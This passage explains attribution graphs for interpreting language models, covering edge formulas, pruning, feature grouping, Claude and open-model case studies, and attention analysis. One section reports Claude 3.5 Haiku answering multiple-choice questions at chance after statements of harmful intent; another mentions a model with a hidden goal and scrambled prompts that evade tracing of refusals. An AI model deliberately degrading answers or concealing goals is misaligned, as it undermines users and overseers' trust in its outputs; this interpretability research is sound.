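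$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(d_s^{\,\ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell}\; e_t$$

Here $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the source's decoder vector for writing to layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ describes every route from the source's position at layer $\ell$ to the target's position at its own layer. At each step, a route either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through an attention head, which multiplies it by the recorded attention weight and the head's value and output matrices. Routes through MLPs are excluded because the CLT's features replace that part of the computation.

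An attribution graph might link a feature for the word "Digital" to a later feature, active on the final "N", that promotes continuations starting with "D". In this example, which uses invented numbers, one attention head at "N" puts half its attention on "Digital". With full attention, it would add 0.4 units of input to the later feature for each unit of the "Digital" feature's activation. The virtual weight is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and if the "Digital" feature has an activation of 3, the edge is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6.

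The method computes all of a target's incoming edges together, because computing each one separately would be slow. It starts with the target's encoder vector and runs a backward pass through the original model, with attention patterns and normalisation held fixed and the MLPs blocked. This gives a gradient at every earlier layer and position, and a dot product with each source's decoder vectors gives the edges. Each target needs one backward pass, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of active features. For long prompts, one can start at the output and work back only from the most influential features. The circuit-tracer library stops after 7,500 features by default.

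### What an edge predicts

The sum of a feature's incoming edges is its pre-activation, the value that JumpReLU receives:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

(The paper prints $w$ instead of $A$ in this sum, but its own definition of an edge requires $A$.)

Suppose the feature that promotes "D" has three incoming edges: 0.6 from "Digital", 0.5 from a feature for being inside an acronym, and −0.2 from an error node. Its pre-activation is 0.6 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.9. If its threshold is 0.5, the feature activates at 0.9.

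Removing the "Digital" feature leaves the downstream feature with an input of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, which is below its threshold, so it switches off. Its activation falls by 0.9, although the edge from "Digital" was only 0.6. Removing the acronym feature instead leaves 0.4, which also switches it off. Removing either feature or both lowers the activation by 0.9, so the separate effects add up to twice the joint effect.

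The graph is therefore linear only in pre-activations. An edge gives the exact size of one contribution to a sum, but the effect of removing that contribution depends on the threshold and the rest of the sum. *DifFRACT* (2026), which borrows this construction to trace circuits in an image-generation model, also decomposes the pre-activation, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines its edges by the same product of activation and virtual weight.

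The graph published with *Circuit Tracing* gives real values for the acronym prompt. One feature in layer 15 promotes tokens that continue an acronym with "DA". The weights displayed for its inputs add up to 1 if one ignores their signs, so each is a share of the total:

| Source of the input | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Features for "Analytics" | 25% |
| Features for "Digital" | 18% |
| Error nodes | 14% |
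| Features that promote "D" as the next letter | 11% |
| Features for "Group" | 2% |
| Everything else | 30% |

The small share for "Group" fits the label, since the "G" comes after "DA". But the error nodes, which the graph does not explain, contribute nearly as much as the features for "Digital".

### Compared with gradient patching

Like the scores in attribution patching, an edge is a gradient multiplied by the size of a change. Switching off the source feature changes its activation by $0 - a_s$, and this changes the target's pre-activation by

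$$(0 - a_s) \times \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial a_s} = -A_{s \to t}$$

This is the formula for attribution patching with zero as the corrupted value. It would be an approximation in the original model, where attention, normalisation and the MLPs all respond nonlinearly, but it is exact in the local replacement model, where every direct route between two features is linear. The saturated attention head that made attribution patching inaccurate causes no error here, because its attention pattern cannot change. However, the edges are exact only for the replacement model, which is a stand-in for the original.

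Ameisen and colleagues consider what happened to the nonlinearity. Some of it appears as paths through several features, which a person can examine. Some remains in the frozen attention patterns and normalisation factors, which the graph does not explain. The rest may have disappeared through what they call the bad option, in which the CLT learned a linear shortcut that usually gives the right output without following the MLP's actual computation.

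The formula also needs no corrupted prompt, so researchers do not have to write matched pairs of prompts or decide which part of a prompt matters before studying it. Its baseline is zero, which is more natural for a feature than for an attention head because a feature is inactive on most tokens.

A patching experiment that paired the acronym prompt with another organisation's name would miss the features that respond to the start of an acronym, because both prompts activate them. The attribution graph includes these features, along with everything else that contributed to the answer. Ameisen and colleagues' diagrams often omit such necessary but unsurprising features, including those that respond to a prompt being a maths problem.

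### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning keeps the parts with the most influence on the output, in four steps:

1. Replace every edge by its absolute value, then divide by the sum of the target's inputs, so that each node's incoming edges add up to 1.
2. For every node, multiply these shares along each path to the output and add up the results. The total is the node's influence.
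3. Rank the nodes by influence and keep those at the top until they account for 80% of the total.
4. Score each remaining edge by its share multiplied by the influence of its target, and keep the top edges that account for 98% of that total.

Suppose the "dag" output gets 70% of its input from a feature that promotes "dag" and 30% directly from the "Digital" feature. If the first of these gets 40% of its own input from "Digital", then "Digital" has an influence of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. For the whole graph, let $N$ be the matrix of shares. The matrix of influences is

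$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

where $N$ covers paths of one step, $N^2$ paths of two steps, and so on. If several outputs are likely, the method weights them by their probability.

Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, while the share of the behaviour that the graph explains falls by about 20%. Ameisen and colleagues measure this share with a completeness score. They calculate how much of each node's input comes from features and tokens instead of error nodes, then take an average, weighting each node by its influence. In a pruned graph, the removed nodes count as errors. The table shows the trade-off for a second acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG".

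| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The researchers chose the default pruning setting by hand and describe it as arbitrary. Pruning also reintroduces some search error. It ranks nodes one at a time, so it can discard many weak features that matter together. Because it ignores signs, two inputs of +5 and −5 count as the strongest in the graph even though they cancel.

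A stricter measure, the replacement score, is the share of influence on the output that traces all the way back to the prompt's tokens. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which 18L completes with "telephone", the CLT graph has a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 after pruning at the default setting. With per-layer transcoders, completeness is almost the same (0.78), but the replacement score is only 0.37. Path length probably explains much of the gap. If a fifth of the input is missing at every step, a two-step path keeps 0.8² = 64% of its influence and a four-step path keeps only 41%.

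Lindsey and colleagues found that a stand-in that imitates the model's outputs better does not always produce a more complete graph. When they trained a set of GPT-2 transcoders further to match the model's predictions, the KL divergence between the stand-in's predictions and GPT-2's fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. They also recommend training transcoders with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should contain, so that some of the simplification happens during pruning.

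### Labels and supernodes

The method so far produces a graph of numbered features. A person then has to label each feature from the text that activates it and the tokens whose logits it raises. Features near the input and output are the easiest to label. For example, one feature in the acronym graph activates just before "dag" in the surname Mesdag and the coating Aquadag, and raises the logit of "dag" more than that of any other token. Ameisen and colleagues label it "say 'dag'". Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and labelling them may also require looking at their neighbours in the graph.

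Errors in feature labels can be hard to notice. In a study of addition, the team labeled a feature as detecting any sum ending in 5, when it actually detected a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They discovered the mistake because they could run the model on every pair of numbers up to 99. No comparable check exists for a feature that represents, for example, a kind of harmful request.

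Several features often have the same role. Three of those active on "Digital" respond to the word in different cases and contexts, but only its first letter matters for this prompt. Ameisen and colleagues therefore merge them into a supernode, a group of features treated as one unit. They look for features that promote one another and push later nodes in the same direction. Grouping is more necessary in a larger CLT, because its features are more specific. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. In the largest CLT, almost half of the features that promote "during" were active on only one prompt.

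After grouping, the acronym graph shows three main paths. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for their own initial in the right position. The features for "D" and "A" feed a group that promotes "DA", and all of them feed a group that promotes "DAG". Each word also has a direct edge to the output, which represents what attention heads carry there without passing through any later feature. Other features represent that the text is inside an acronym that already has its "N". The word "National" contributes very little. The team suspects it acts mainly by changing where the model attends, which the graph cannot show.

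This diagram leaves out much of the detailed graph, including the strongest single input to the "say 'dag'" feature. That input is negative, comes from a feature for "n" at the start of a word, and makes up 15% of the total. Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how much of the model's behaviour their simplified diagrams explain, and they left readers to judge whether the groups make sense.

Grouping by hand is also slow. The team tried to automate it by clustering features with similar decoder vectors or similar connections, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed. The later *ADAG* (2026) clusters features automatically and writes a description of each group. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) give a language model the feature descriptions and ask it to sort them into groups. By automated measures, the model's groups were as interpretable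 as those made by people. On 100 prompts that required two steps of reasoning about capitals, it produced a group for the intermediate step in 97, though the researchers already knew which group to look for. They also had the pipeline annotate 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia text, where nobody knew the mechanism in advance, and used a language model to pick out the ones worth human review.

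## What attribution graphs found and how it was checked, 2025 to 2026

An attribution graph with labelled nodes is still a hypothesis about the model, because it describes how a stand-in for the model processes a single prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku and then tested them by changing features inside the original model.

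### From Dallas to Austin

Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could reach the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it may have memorised the ending of a similar sentence.

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both a two-step route and a shortcut. In the two-step route, features for Dallas promote features for Texas. The word "capital" promotes a group of features labelled "say a capital", and this group and the Texas features together promote "say Austin".

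They then suppressed one group of features at a time in Claude by setting the features to a negative multiple of their original values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and Claude named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but not "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", Claude gave answers that were not capitals.

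Swapping features gave stronger evidence that Claude works out the state before naming its capital. The team made a second graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found California features where the first graph had Texas features. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". If Claude had only memorised an answer for Dallas, changing the state features would not have produced the capital of California. Other swaps also worked, but some that replaced Texas with a place outside the United States needed stronger activation.

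### Planning a rhyme

Claude follows the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" leads back to the line break, before the second line begins. At the line break, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" promote features for candidate words, including "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate-word features feed "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected Claude to write most of the second line before settling on a rhyme.

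To test the location, the team suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activated a "green" feature taken from another poem, at one token at a time. The probability of the final word changed only when they did this at the line break.

The planned word also affects the words that lead up to it. In a separate graph for the word "like", the same "rabbit" features promote a group of features that is active before comparisons such as "like a". Suppressing the "rabbit" features made Claude write a transition that suited "habit" instead.

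The team then injected the "rabbit" or "green" feature into a random sample of 25 poems, and Claude ended its line with that word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The new line leads naturally to its last word but does not rhyme with "light".

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the other poems, the transcoder may lack features for the planned words, or Claude may not have planned. Their other case studies include antonyms in three languages, addition, medical diagnosis, invented answers, refusals, written reasoning that does not match the internal computation, and a model with a hidden goal.

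### How to test a graph

Steering a feature means changing its activation and passing the change on to the model. This is complicated with a cross-layer transcoder, because each feature writes to many layers. Adding its contribution at every layer as the model runs could count the same effect twice, since a change in layer 2 may already alter what layer 3 produces. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a procedure they call constrained patching:

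1. Run the prompt normally and record the MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Multiply the feature's activation by a chosen factor, and choose the last layer of the intervention.
3. Calculate how the new activation changes each MLP output up to that layer, and fix those outputs at the new values.
4. Let the later MLPs recompute, with attention patterns still frozen, and compare later features and the final output with the normal run.

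In the invented acronym example, a "Digital" feature has an activation of 3 and a virtual weight of 0.2 to a feature that promotes "D". The "D" feature's total input is 0.9. Multiplying the "Digital" feature's activation by −1 changes it from 3 to −3. This lowers the "D" feature's input by 6 × 0.2 = 1.2, to −0.3, and the "D" feature switches off.

That result is almost certain because the intervention uses the same decoder and encoder vectors that gave the edge its weight. Ameisen and colleagues point out that only effects further along, such as whether "say DAG" also weakens, provide a real test. Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in the model's final answer, which are easy to interpret and do not depend on these details of the method.

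In the acronym graph, suppressing a word's features weakened the features for its initial. Suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the "say DA" features.

Addition gave a more mixed result, because the graph correctly showed which part of the answer would change when features were suppressed, but not always what it would change to. For "calc: 36+59=", Claude's graph has one route for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which keeps the tens digit and ends as if Claude had added 9 and 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 should then have given 92, as if Claude had added 6 and 6, but the answer was 91.

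Researchers also have considerable freedom in choosing the layers and strength of an intervention. For each group in the acronym study, Ameisen and colleagues tried different layer ranges and used the one that most reduced the logit of the right answer. They describe their choice of strength as somewhat ad hoc. Suppressing "say A" with a factor of −1 barely affected the answer, but a factor of −5 did affect it. To make Claude produce synonyms instead of antonyms, Lindsey and colleagues had to activate the synonym features at six times their normal level.

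This freedom makes a positive result easier to get, although Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the interventions need to be this strong because the features capture only part of each mechanism.

### How well the predictions hold

Ameisen and colleagues also tested their graphs more systematically. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A feature's influence score, which adds up all its paths to the output, predicted this change better than its activation or its direct edge to the output did.

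They then compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with how much the second feature changed when the first was ablated. The Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, was 0.72. This comparison ignores signs, so it doesn't test whether the graph correctly distinguishes promotion from suppression. Some of the agreement is also guaranteed in advance, for the same reason that direct effects are nearly certain.

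A broader test made the same change in the local replacement model and the original, then compared the effects on later layers. One layer after the intervention, the cosine similarity between the two models' changes was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The normalised squared error was about 0.4. With a cosine of 0.8, this error could not fall below about 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, even if the replacement model's changes had the best possible size. The replacement model therefore gets the size of the changes about right at that layer, and its error is mostly in their direction.

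The two models diverge further with each layer. The direction of the changes gradually becomes less accurate, and their size can become badly wrong, especially with larger CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the errors in size come from freezing the normalisation factors, which the original model adjusts as the residual stream changes. Per-layer transcoders had similar accuracy in direction, but their errors grew slightly faster over several layers.

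These results look worse than those of the case studies, partly because the case studies use a less demanding test. They usually check whether the activity of a whole group of features rises or falls, at whichever layer shows the largest effect. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuit descriptions may be accurate only at a very coarse level. Checking a long chain of features therefore requires interventions at several points along it.

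Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this figure is hard to quantify precisely. Their published examples are successes and cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. These examples show that a mechanism exists on certain prompts, but not how common it is.

### Open tools and a known circuit

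From May 2025, outside researchers could use the circuit-tracer library through the website Neuronpedia to generate and label graphs without hardware of their own. In their joint review, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath counted more than 7,000 graphs made there.

Training a new CLT has also become more practical. *CLT-Forge* reports training one for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in 17 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors. Its graphs had a replacement score of about 0.8.

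According to Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's review, the replications reproduced many of the original findings. The graphs generally made sense, though they had gaps and some parts couldn't be interpreted, but the small open models had less interesting behaviour to study. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, by Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, notes that two-step circuits in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2B look similar to Claude's. Another team has since repeated the Dallas study with neurons instead of learned features.

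*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, studied the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small. Other researchers had traced this task by hand in 2023, which gave an account to compare against. The Goodfire researchers trained a CLT with about 590,000 features on the model and drew a graph for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They selected the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely answers, then measured which end years each feature promotes for every possible start year.

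The graph led to relevant features without the hand-designed interventions of the 2023 study, but these features were less tidy than the neurons in that study. The feature with the strongest edge to "18" promotes large end years almost regardless of the start year, so it would promote 62 even when the start year is 90. One feature affects the answer only for start years from 6 to 14, and another only for 11. A third promotes small numbers, which is wrong for this task. Goodfire also found an unexpected feature that promotes even numbers after odd ones. In ordinary text, this feature is active just before the second half of contrasts such as "pros and cons".

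The features may be narrow partly because the graph was built from a single prompt, since a graph for 1711 will select features that respond to 11. Goodfire suggests that combining several prompts might give a cleaner circuit. The test also measured each feature's direct effect separately, so it could miss comparisons that several features perform together.

### Planning in open models

Planning carried over less completely than two-step reasoning. Hanna and Ameisen divide planning into two parts, which they tested in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that prepares for that word.

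The simplest test requires planning only one word ahead. "Someone who handles financial records is" should be followed by "an" because the word after that should be "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model produced "an" on more than 80% of the prompts that required it, while the two smallest models always produced "a". In the graphs, features for "accountant" promoted "an", partly through other features.

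Setting these planning features to zero made "an" less likely on prompts where the model had succeeded. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where the model had failed, including in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Multiplying random features did not help. The interventions had almost no effect when the right word was "a", which the models tend to choose anyway. The effects were much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, so that the planning features could act only directly on the output. This counts against the simpler explanation that the "accountant" features just raise the logit of "an" directly.

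The largest model rhymed couplets about 60% of the time. Its graphs show a different mechanism from the one in Claude. The model writes most of the second line with little planning. Features that detect the approaching end of the line then direct attention back to the end of the first line, and the model copies the rhyme sound forward.

Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and injected those of another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test backward planning, they removed the last word from lines written with and without steering, then had the steered model supply it. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often for both kinds of line, so the steered lines led up to that rhyme no better than the originals did. The larger models did sometimes plan short phrases,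 such as "in the night", but features for this kind of planning appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the line-break mechanism in three model families without using transcoders. They paired first lines that end in different rhymes, such as "fright" and "fear", and patched the model's internal state from one line into the other, either at the rhyme word or at the line break. The table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme when they patched every layer at once.

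| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the line break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. In the largest model of each family, a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme much better from the state at the line break than from the state one token later. The Qwen and Llama models therefore have the information at the line break but do not seem to use it. Size alone cannot explain the difference, because the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B.

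In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced the effect to five attention heads that carry information from the rhyme word to the line break. Patching only this route produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, while replacing the whole state at the best single layer produced it 63% of the time. These rates come from only five pairs of prompts. They also measure the rhyme sound, so they support the location Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude but do not show that Gemma has chosen a particular word or writes towards it.

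### Automatic labels and images

Reading an attribution graph by hand can take an experienced person about two hours. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) automated the grouping of features and tested the groups by intervention. A language model writes a few extra prompts about the concepts in the original prompt, and fixed rules group features by the words on which they are most active. For the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, this put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, including "Texas" and "Say (Austin)".

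They then repeated the state swap for all 2,450 ordered pairs of US states. Suppressing the first state's groups and activating the second's made the model output the second state's capital for 72.8% of pairs, compared with 0.7% for random features from the same layers. The rate was 4.2% when features were chosen by their influence in the graph instead of their labels. Where a human-labelled graph was available, the automatic groups did about as well, succeeding on 40 of 49 swaps compared with 38 for the human-labelled groups.

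These rates use the best result for each pair after trying seven combinations of groups and searching for the right strength. The random features had a similar search, so the labels matter. But some combinations activate the answer's own features, such as "Say (Austin)", and success with those does not show that the model uses the state as an intermediate step. Success also varied by topic, from 77.8% of swaps between authors of books to 41.7% between company founders and 18.9% between painters.

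*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* extended attribution graphs to Gemma-3-4B, which takes images as well as text. The researchers trained a transcoder for each MLP and used attention maps to see which parts of an image a feature responds to. Features that combine visual and semantic concepts appeared only in the higher layers. The researchers also traced how the model does maths from images, why it miscounts the fingers on a six-fingered hand, and how it associates Mars with a space shuttle. However, they intervened on a version of the model in which transcoders had replaced the MLPs, so these tests cannot show where the transcoders' computations differ from those of the original MLPs.

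## Where an attribution graph departs from the model

Interventions on the original model show that attribution graphs are sometimes wrong, and researchers have traced many of the mismatches to particular steps of the method. When they build a graph, they freeze the attention patterns and add error terms for whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct. The transcoder can also learn a different mechanism from the one the model uses, and each graph covers only one prompt.

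### Why a head attended where it did

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph has a strong edge from features on the first "Sally" directly to the output. That edge is correct but explains little, because it doesn't show why the attention heads attended to "Sally" rather than another word. Ameisen and colleagues accept that their method could count as a step backwards here, because earlier work on small models had already explained this behaviour, which is called induction. They found the graphs essentially useless on many prompts where the important computation happens in attention.

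Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, supplied the missing part. Before the softmax, a head's attention score depends on the residual stream at two positions, the query position $x_q$ (where the head attends from) and the key position $x_k$ (where it attends to):

$$\text{score} = x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights. A sparse autoencoder splits each of the two vectors into features, a bias and an error term. Multiplying out gives one term for every pair of features:

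$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, a_j \left(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

Here $a_i$ and $v_i$ are the activation and direction of a feature at the query position, and $a_j$ and $v_j$ are those of a feature at the key position. Suppose the query feature has an activation of 2, the key feature has an activation of 3, and the bracket is 0.5. The pair adds 3.0 to the score. A negative bracket would lower the score. With 100 active features at each position, every head has 10,000 such products, so researchers read only the largest.

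In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that copy the name attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only in the keys of these heads. Claude then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally". This took interventions on 3–10% of all heads, probably because other heads began attending to "Sally" when the first ones stopped, like the backup name movers in the IOI circuit. When the researchers froze the other heads' attention, they needed fewer than half as many interventions.

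Researchers also need to know which heads carry a given edge. In a cross-layer transcoder's graph, an edge can span many layers, and the number of possible routes through successive heads grows exponentially with that distance. Kamath and colleagues therefore used features of the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans a single layer. The contribution of head $h$ to an edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is then

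$$a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^{\top} O_h V_h\, v_s\right) \times \text{attention}_h(p_s, p_t)$$

where $O_h$ and $V_h$ are the head's output and value matrices and $p_s$ and $p_t$ are the two positions. The drawback is that the original MLPs again lie between one feature and the next, which brings back the prompt-dependent links that transcoders had removed. Two alternatives avoided chains of heads in other ways, but they accumulated so much error that error nodes dominated the graphs.

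Claude answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. The ordinary attribution graphs for both prompts have strong edges from features on "banana", but nothing in those features explains why the answers differ. The team found that one group of attention heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another group does so when they clash. This surprised them, because they had expected Claude to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question. Suppressing a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads help to distinguish 18+5=23 from 18+6=23.

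### Harmful intent and wrong answers

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to a safety-relevant behaviour. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 of their two-option multiple-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when they put a statement of harmful intent before each question. Guessing would score about 50%, so Claude was not consistently avoiding the right answer.

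The team first checked whether the statement changed which answer Claude represented as correct. A "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases. They then checked whether the heads that normally select the answer still attended to the right option, which would mean a later component reversed the choice. Those heads often attended to the wrong option, so the interference happened at or before the attention step.

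Normally, "correct answer" features in the keys interact positively with query features that signal a multiple-choice answer is due. This interaction continued when the prompt showed harmful intent, but a second one competed with it. A "refuse and redirect" query feature, active when Claude detects harm and offers an alternative, interacted negatively with "harm detection" features in the keys. In one answer-selecting head, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random feature pairs. The "refuse and redirect" feature barely interacted with the "correct answer" features.

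The table shows, with invented numbers, how the second interaction can reverse the choice. It ignores all other positions.

| | Right option | Wrong option | Attention to right option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score without harmful intent | 4.0 | 1.5 | 92% |
| Change from the harm interaction | −3.0 | −0.3 | – |
| Score with harmful intent | 1.0 | 1.2 | 45% |

A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so lowering both options' scores equally would not change its output. The harm interaction has to lower the right option's score more than the other's.

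Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect, which is good evidence that it acts through attention. The role of the keys is less clear. Activating the "harm detection" feature on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%, but suppressing it on the right option did not consistently restore the answer. Error terms also interacted with the refusal feature in ways the team did not work out, and Anthropic presents the study as preliminary. An ordinary attribution graph could not have revealed this mechanism, because it treats the changed attention pattern as given.

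Splitting up the attention score does not fully explain the attention pattern either. The softmax normalizes scores across positions, so a head may attend to one word mainly because another feature lowered the score of a different word. Kamath and colleagues could find such cases by inspecting other positions but had no automatic way to identify them.

### Heads and attention transcoders in 2026

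The name "answer selection" describes what those heads do on multiple-choice questions. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool for examining a head across ordinary text. They found no multiple-choice questions among the examples that most activated one of these heads. That head seems to find whatever earlier content the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat, such as a sentiment label or the next speaker in a dialogue. The team thinks this is probably a single function but could not describe it precisely enough to test.

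Another head, which earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line, also connects the pieces of long words and of years. The model splits "1776" into "1" and "776", for example, and the head attends from the second piece to the first. It does this strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that had not been apparent from its attention patterns or features.

The words in a prompt can also mislead researchers about what an attention head responds to. One head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a" because an earlier head had written a feature for Zambia at that position. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. This fits their other evidence that the head attends between places that do not belong together. Lin and Chanin (2026) announced in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*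 that outside researchers could use HeadVis on more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

Several teams have tried to do for attention what transcoders do for MLPs. Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs keep the model's attention patterns. Multi-token transcoders give each feature a mixture of existing heads' patterns, and low-rank sparse attention learns new patterns. Luger and colleagues point out that in all three, each feature writes in only one direction. A head that copies any word it attends to therefore splits into many features, even if copying is best understood as one function. It also remains hard to interpret why each feature attends where it does.

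Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split the space in which queries and keys interact into a few interpretable parts. A more drastic option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer positions. In the retrained model, 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads were needed to account for 90% of the attention behind an edge. This simpler explanation applies to the retrained GPT-2 and may not apply to the original.

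### Computation without a source

Because error nodes have no inputs, a researcher who traces an answer back to one can go no further.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the most recent measurements in *Cross-Layer TopK*. They trained four cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with 8 billion parameters and 36 layers, and scored their graphs on the same 100 prompts. The transcoders differ in how they choose which features may be active.

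| How the transcoder limits active features | Active features per token, all layers | Variance of MLP outputs left unexplained | Completeness score | Replacement score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JumpReLU with a penalty | 452 | 32.2% | 0.897 | 0.589 |
| Ten in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.894 | 0.577 |
| One budget for all layers and a whole batch of tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.889 | 0.578 |
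| One budget per token for all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.902 | 0.617 |

Error nodes supply only about a tenth of the direct input to the important nodes, but about 40% of the influence on the answer starts at error nodes because the losses add up along each path.

Zhuo and colleagues' fix, shown in the last row, is to share the feature budget across layers. Middle layers are much harder to reproduce than others. With ten features in every layer, the transcoder left over 40% of the variance unexplained in layers 15 to 19, compared with 5–12% in the first few layers. Sharing the budget lets the transcoder use more features where they help most, which raised the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617.

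Larger transcoders also reduce the unexplained variance, but slowly. In one set of experiments, doubling the number of available features reduced it by about 11%. If that trend continued, halving it would take a transcoder about 76 times as large. Using all of a model's own neurons instead leaves no variance unexplained, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports a replacement score of 1.0 for that case. With only 10 to 100 active units, one family of transcoders scored higher than neurons and another did not.

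These averages come from fairly ordinary text, where the model had predicted the next token correctly. Results can be far worse on unusual prompts. Ameisen and colleagues describe how Claude refused a prompt with scrambled letters and capitals that asked for password-stealing software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace what had activated the refusal features. People trying to get around a model's safeguards often write prompts like this, and the graphs may be least informative on such prompts.

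### How a transcoder learns a shortcut

Error nodes mark what a graph leaves unexplained. But a transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output perfectly by a different method, and error nodes don't show that difference because the error is zero.

Even a transcoder for a single layer can depart from the model. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) used a layer that computes the absolute value of each input separately, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned the same units. When 5% of the training data was a single repeated input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, the transcoder learned a feature that recognised this input and produced the whole answer. The original layer has no such unit. The feature lowers the sparsity penalty because the transcoder can handle a common input with one active feature instead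 of three.

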